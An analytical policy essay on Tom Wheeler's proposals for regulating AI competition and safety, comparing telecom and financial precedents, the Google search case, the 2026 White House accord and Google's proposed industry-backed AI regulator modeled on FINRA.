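Ramzanali traces the idea back to the telegraph. In 1846 Samuel Morse's company adopted a bylaw that "the first to come shall be first served", with exceptions such as government messages in emergencies. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones by adding the words "or telephone". His most useful precedent is the FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which stopped AT&T from discriminating against other companies' equipment on its network. Answering machines, fax machines and modems followed. But AT&T's customers had no other network to turn to, while a startup today can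 choose among at least three major model providers.

### Lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996

Wheeler finds a broader precedent in the 1996 law that opened telephone and cable markets to competition. Digital technology had enabled cable companies to carry phone calls and phone companies to carry video. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he praises Congress for regulating market structure without trying to predict how the technology would develop. Congress told the FCC to find and remove chokepoints, and the commission took more than 100 actions to carry out the law.

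Wheeler proposes the same order for AI. An independent agency would first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, subject to safety and national security. It would then oversee effects such as discrimination and unsafe products. He says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see. He confuses competitors' access with regulators' access. A government can inspect a closed model without opening it to rival companies, and Ramzanali recommends such inspection in testimony, through mandatory testing before release.

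The 1996 Act is also a warning about access rules. It required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors at rates based on cost. The competitors said they could not enter the market otherwise, because they would have to build a second network before they had any customers. The established companies said that cheap leases discouraged everyone from building networks. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's first list of the parts that companies had to share, finding that the commission had not properly considered whether competitors needed them. An appeals court struck down much of the later lists.

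In 2003 the FCC exempted most new fiber lines to homes from the requirement to share them with competitors, and Verizon began building a large fiber network the next year. Opponents of sharing can cite this, although competition from cable companies also gave Verizon a reason to build. The dispute matters mainly for Wheeler's broader demand for access to computing power and models, which might require a regulator to set prices. A rule that only forbids unequal treatment interferes less with investment, but it also helps a startup less when the provider charges everyone too much.

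Wheeler concedes that "scale won" after 1996. Cable systems merged into a few national companies, and much of the old AT&T, which the government had broken up in the 1980s, came back together. He concludes that competition requires constant vigilance. But telecommunications already had an expert agency with a mandate to promote competition, so this history is also a reason to doubt how much a new agency could achieve.

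### The Google search case

Wheeler and Baer cite the government's case against Google's search business as evidence that antitrust enforcement comes too late. The Justice Department sued in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and decided on remedies in September 2025. In Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025), Wheeler and Baer predicted that appeals could last until 2027 or 2028.

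Mehta banned exclusive deals that make Google the default search engine but still let Google pay for default placement, for which it had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. He ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals and to set up a technical committee to help monitor compliance. Google must also supply qualified competitors with search results and search advertisements, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

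Mehta showed restraint partly because AI chatbots had become popular during the case. He thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Wheeler and Baer reply that Google still had almost 90% of the worldwide search market in August 2025, and that chatbots accounted for less than 1% of website traffic in one study. They also object that the court relied on competition from AI but did little to keep the AI market competitive. Baer and Wheeler (2026) returned to the theme in September 2026 in *Too little, too late*.

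The dates support their argument about speed. The case also shows a danger of early rules, because a regulator writing detailed requirements for search engines in 2020 would probably not have foreseen chatbots. A general duty not to discriminate would have stayed useful for longer. It is less certain that either approach would have reduced Google's share. From 2020 the European Commission made Google offer new Android users a choice of search engines. According to AEI, a free-market think tank, economists found that this moved market share by only about one percentage point.

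### Advance rules in Europe

Wheeler said in an interview with McCarthy (2026), in *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, "I think we have a lot to learn ..." The European Union's Digital Markets Act is the closest existing law to what he wants for competition. It forbids large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers from favoring their own products or discriminating against businesses that depend on them, and the Commission does not have to prove an illegal monopoly first.

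The European law was only somewhat faster than the Google case. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, two months after the Justice Department sued. Its main obligations took effect in March 2024, five months before Mehta's first ruling, and the first fines followed in April 2025. But it covered several companies at once, and regulators will not need a new law to act on the next violation.

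The European example is weaker for AI because, as Ramzanali and Wheeler acknowledge, the Commission recently decided not to extend the law to generative AI services. The law is a model for their nondiscrimination rule, but it does not yet apply to the companies they have in mind.

### Falling prices, rivals and an AI bust

Critics doubt that the AI market needs such rules yet. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage of generative AI. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees and warns that acting too early carries risks. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that each layer has different players and that competition can come from unexpected places. CCIA has an interest in that conclusion, but some market evidence supports it. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen rapidly, and the coding tool Cursor lets users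 choose among many companies' models.

Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run or modify, are another check on the largest firms. The startup in the example above could threaten to switch to one, which would limit how badly the owner of its current model could treat it. But the startup would still need to rent computing power, so open-weight models weaken control over models more than control over the cloud.

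Wheeler accepts that models are showing signs of becoming commodities and that competition is squeezing profits. He thinks this is why their owners are moving into applications, where they can make customers dependent on them. An owner could lower its prices for everyone and still favor its own products, so cheap models would not resolve his concern. But he has shown only a motive and a few incidents, not yet a general pattern of discrimination. The Georgetown University CSET paper *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* nevertheless supports early action, on the grounds that delay could entrench the current leaders.

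Today's rivalry might not last either. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned in November that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Fortune (2026), railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending on it peaked at nearly 5% of the economy in the early 1870s. Large technology companies have paid for much of the AI boom from their profits, whereas AI startups rely more on outside investors. If those investors withdrew, the startups would be the most likely to need a buyer.

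Nandlall (2026) suggests in *What will an AI crash look like?* that a crash could instead spread ownership more widely, by letting utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. The largest firms may also be less secure than their profits imply. Ramzanali told the Senate that AI investment increasingly relies on private credit and other complex financing. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is closer to Wheeler's view. It argues that consolidation after a bust could keep the benefits of AI from spreading as widely as those of earlier technologies, though open-weight models might survive as a basis for new competition.

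Antitrust agencies can challenge a merger before it happens, so they would not always be as late as they were with Google. But merger law can allow a dominant company to buy a failing rival if no other acceptable buyer exists, and completed deals are hard to undo. In late 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, as the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026) recounts. A possible bust is therefore a good reason to settle the rules for such acquisitions in advance, although Congress could do so by amending merger law.

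## Voluntary commitments and industry-led AI standards

In 2026, AI companies and the White House offered several alternatives to a digital agency, from signed promises to an industry body under federal supervision. Wheeler asks who would write the rules under each, and whether anyone could penalize a company that broke them.

### The argument against self-regulation

Wheeler's case against self-regulation can be set out in four steps:

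1. An AI company gains by releasing products quickly and reaching a large scale before its rivals do.
2. Other people bear much of the harm when a product goes wrong.
3. A promise without penalties does not change what the company gains or loses.
4. Companies that regulate themselves will therefore take more risk than the public would accept, so an outside body must be able to compel them.

In the slide presentation *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, Wheeler (2025) translates the "fast" in "Move fast and break things" as "externalizing costs and risks before anyone catches on". He contrasts this with the slow consensus-building of democratic government. Nuclear technology is the only modern case he finds in which government policy came before business applications. Nuclear power is unusual, however, because the US government developed the technology itself and then decided when to let companies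 in.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company could spend three months testing a model before release. The delay would cost it $100 million, and the tests would prevent an average of $500 million in harm. If the company expects to bear only $60 million of that harm, it gains $40 million by skipping the tests. A promise to test, with no penalty for breaking it, would not change this calculation. A $50 million fine would change it if the company had a 90% chance of being caught, because skipping the tests would then cost an expected $105 million. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be only $85 million, and the company would still save money by skipping them.

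The four steps leave out the pressures that make up the $60 million. Injured people can sue, business customers can demand proof of security before they buy, and a bad reputation reduces sales. A public promise can also have legal force, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order about its privacy practices. In Wheeler's own example of the fire code, self-interest produced strict standards because the insurers who helped write the sprinkler rules also paid for fire damage.

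These forces are weakest when the victims are not customers, nobody can trace the harm to its source, or the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A severe AI accident might meet all three conditions. Wheeler's argument is therefore stronger for large or diffuse harms than for minor faults that affect a product's buyers.

Even a well-meaning company may fear that its rivals will skip the tests, and it cannot solve that problem alone. A model described by the University of Chicago suggests that companies may support regulation for this reason, because limits that apply to everyone reduce the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety to keep up. This could explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, as *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in December. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political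 Wire, 2026) suggests instead that the companies want rules that would keep out new competitors. Both motives may be at work, and either is a reason not to let the companies write the rules alone.

### The standards proposal at the G7 summit

On June 17, 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met AI executives in Evian, France. The executives worried that each country would regulate AI differently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies.

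Wheeler replied two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He called the executives "sovereigns of intelligence" because governments, businesses and citizens now depend on systems that a handful of companies control. He thought Altman sounded ready to govern if nations did not, but Altman's words, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", read more naturally as a request for governments to act. Wheeler considered the proposal self-serving but advised the G7 to accept it with changes.

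Wheeler's main distinction is between technical and behavioral standards. A technical standard specifies how products work. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which AI companies are developing as a common way for models to connect to outside tools and applications. A behavioral standard specifies how companies must treat the people and businesses that depend on them. Wheeler's examples include letting application developers connect to models, opening access to computing power, and auditing companies' conduct. He thinks companies would prefer to stop at technical standards, which solve the companies' own problems and let governments appear to be doing something.

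Wheeler would amend industry-led standard setting by including governments and civil society and by making the resulting standards enforceable. He argues that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion, not a standard". That is too sweeping, since one of his own examples of a successful standard is TCP/IP, the basic protocol of the internet. Companies follow it without the threat of fines because a product that didn't use it couldn't communicate with others. But a company that ignored a rule on fair access might gain an advantage, so the need for enforcement is much clearer for behavioral standards.

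Wheeler draws his precedents from finance. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with serious failings. He also cites the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors from a slightly larger group of countries created in 1974. Wheeler mistakenly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee issued Basel III, a set of stricter requirements for banks, after that crisis.

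The mistake does not affect his point about enforcement, because national regulators did turn Basel standards into binding rules. But these precedents offer little support for his other amendment. The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors, and neither banks nor civil society have seats. The Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on countries, and a US-led AI body would be unlikely to blacklist the United States. Basel also depends on every member already having a bank regulator. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, so it would still need a domestic body to enforce an international standard, either Wheeler's digital agency or an existing agency with new powers.

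Brookings discloses with the G7 article that its donors include Google and Meta, which are among the companies Wheeler wants to regulate, and states that donations do not influence its authors' findings. Wheeler's demand for binding rules goes against these donors' immediate interests, so their influence is unlikely to explain his views.

### Informal control of model releases

Governments had more power over the companies than Wheeler's talk of rival sovereigns implies. Five days before the meeting at Evian, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a publication on law and national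 security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The administration had publicly opposed anything like a drug-approval system for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted they could not leave the companies entirely alone, and that fears about cyberattacks had pushed them into "improvised regulation" twice that summer. It also reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release.

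These interventions show that the government can act in days under existing law, whereas one of Wheeler's codes might take nine months or more. They also support his preference for published rules, because when a test's criteria are unpublished, a company cannot prepare for it and its competitors cannot check whether officials treat everyone alike. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to leading models. By early November his administration was refusing to release information about it, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

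### Existential risk

By September Wheeler was writing about safety more directly. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) evaluated efforts to regulate the most advanced AI and stressed that laboratories must make decisions in the public interest. That month he and his colleague Bill Galston discussed proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, and their implications for competition and safety, on a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026).

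In March, Wheeler and Baer had described concentrated power as a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control. The September article need not conflict with that view, because a less immediate danger can still justify regulation. Wheeler also returned to concentrated power in November, when he warned about the effects of an AI bust. His interest in safety seems to have broadened his case for oversight without replacing the original.

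The two concerns can nevertheless call for different rules. A provider that withholds a dangerous model from unvetted customers has a good reason to treat customers unequally, and a regulator would have to distinguish this from shutting out a competitor. Companies that cooperate on safety could also use that cooperation to limit competition. If rivals agreed among themselves to delay their products, for example, they might violate antitrust law.

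Wheeler had addressed this problem two years earlier with Blair Levin, another former FCC official, in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). They argued that oversight should encourage companies to collaborate on safety without letting them form anticompetitive alliances. They proposed a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing checks on compliance. Officials supervising the process could stop companies from writing weak standards and from using safety as a cover for collusion.

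### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company's main commitments were to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check whether they were effective, and have a committee of its board review the reports of internal and external auditors.

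Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people might oversee the effort. Its text left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Amodei said at the time that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

The following week Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This problem is separate from the lack of penalties. An auditor who checks a company only against its own controls can confirm that it followed them, but not that they were strict enough. A company might promise to test whether its models help with cyberattacks and pass its audit without ever testing whether they give teenagers dangerous advice.

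Other critics focused on enforcement. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) was more hopeful but concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the companies' joint commitment with the White House "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

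Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced deadlines on December 3. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Those standards could partly address Wheeler's October objection, because companies would no longer be entirely free to decide what their controls must cover. How far they address it depends on how demanding they are and how much the companies influence them. The schedule is also awkward because companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and setting a deadline does not create a penalty for a company that fails its audit.

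### Supervised self-regulation

In June 2026, Google proposed a more formal arrangement, an independent, industry-backed Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) under federal oversight. FARO would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits, according to *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* by Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs.

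The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' regulator that Wheeler and his co-authors cited as a precedent in 2020. Thomas (2026), who proposed a similar regulator for AI in April, recounts how quickly the idea spread. Hassabis endorsed it in July and wanted the new body operating before the end of the year. The table compares Google's outline with the White House accord and with FINRA.

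| | White House accord | Google's proposal | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each company | The AI industry | Brokerage firms |
| Who writes the rules | Each company, subject to minimum standards due in January 2027 | The new organization, under federal oversight | FINRA, usually with SEC approval |
| Who audits | An outside auditor hired by the company | Independent auditors, whose work the organization verifies | FINRA's own examiners |
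| Who punishes | Nobody | Nobody, if a company declines an audit | FINRA, subject to SEC review |

The most important difference is that American brokers generally must join FINRA to deal with the public, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A voluntary version would have no such power over a company that stayed out. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis's plan would also be voluntary at first, and suggested this might help it win Trump's support.

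The Cato Institute (2026) describes how a stronger version could work. The industry body could investigate a model's safeguards, require the developer to fix them, or recommend that the model lose its safety certification. A federal agency would review the most consequential standards and make the final decision on whether a company must keep a model off the market. Courts might require that the agency make this final decision, since in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

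Industry funding creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the credit-rating system before the 2008 crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. FINRA's main protection is that public members must outnumber industry members on its board, but the Council warns that public members can develop conflicts too. It adds that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an examination of an advanced AI model might.

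Google's proposal is closer to Wheeler's than the label "self-regulation" suggests, since both would use industry expertise to write standards under federal supervision. The main differences are that Wheeler's codes would be compulsory and that his commissioners would make the final decision on their content.

### The case for industry-led schemes

The best argument for giving AI companies a large role is that they employ most of the people who best understand advanced models. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that an industry-funded body could hire such people at market wages, free of government salary limits. The paper also notes that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which a formal public process could replace.

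Tech Policy Press points out that auditors need data and computing power that the companies largely control, and higher pay does not solve that problem. Federal testing also depends on the companies' cooperation, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers. Auditors therefore need a legal right to inspect models, no matter who pays them.

Supporters also expect an industry body to act faster than federal regulators. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that advanced AI develops on a different timescale from conventional federal rulemaking. A private organization could update a test when a new model appeared, without the long process of changing a federal regulation. Speed is less of an advantage when a rule would hurt the companies that must agree to it, as Wheeler learned from the wireless industry's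 consumer code.

Voluntary schemes can also begin without Congress. The six companies signed the White House accord while binding safeguards were stalled in the Senate. In February, Wheeler had noted in Brookings that members of Congress had introduced more than 300 bills related to AI. According to Lawfare, 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, but public support has not been enough to break the deadlock.

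Wheeler accepts much of the argument about expertise, so he would give industry seats on his Code Council, but he rejects letting companies decide whether to comply. To address the concern about speed, he proposes codes that the agency can revise, though each would take months to write.

Wheeler has no comparable answer to the problem that only Congress can create his agency. But a supervised industry body with FINRA's powers would face the same obstacle, because compulsory membership would almost certainly require a new statute. Only voluntary schemes can start immediately, and companies can ignore or leave them.
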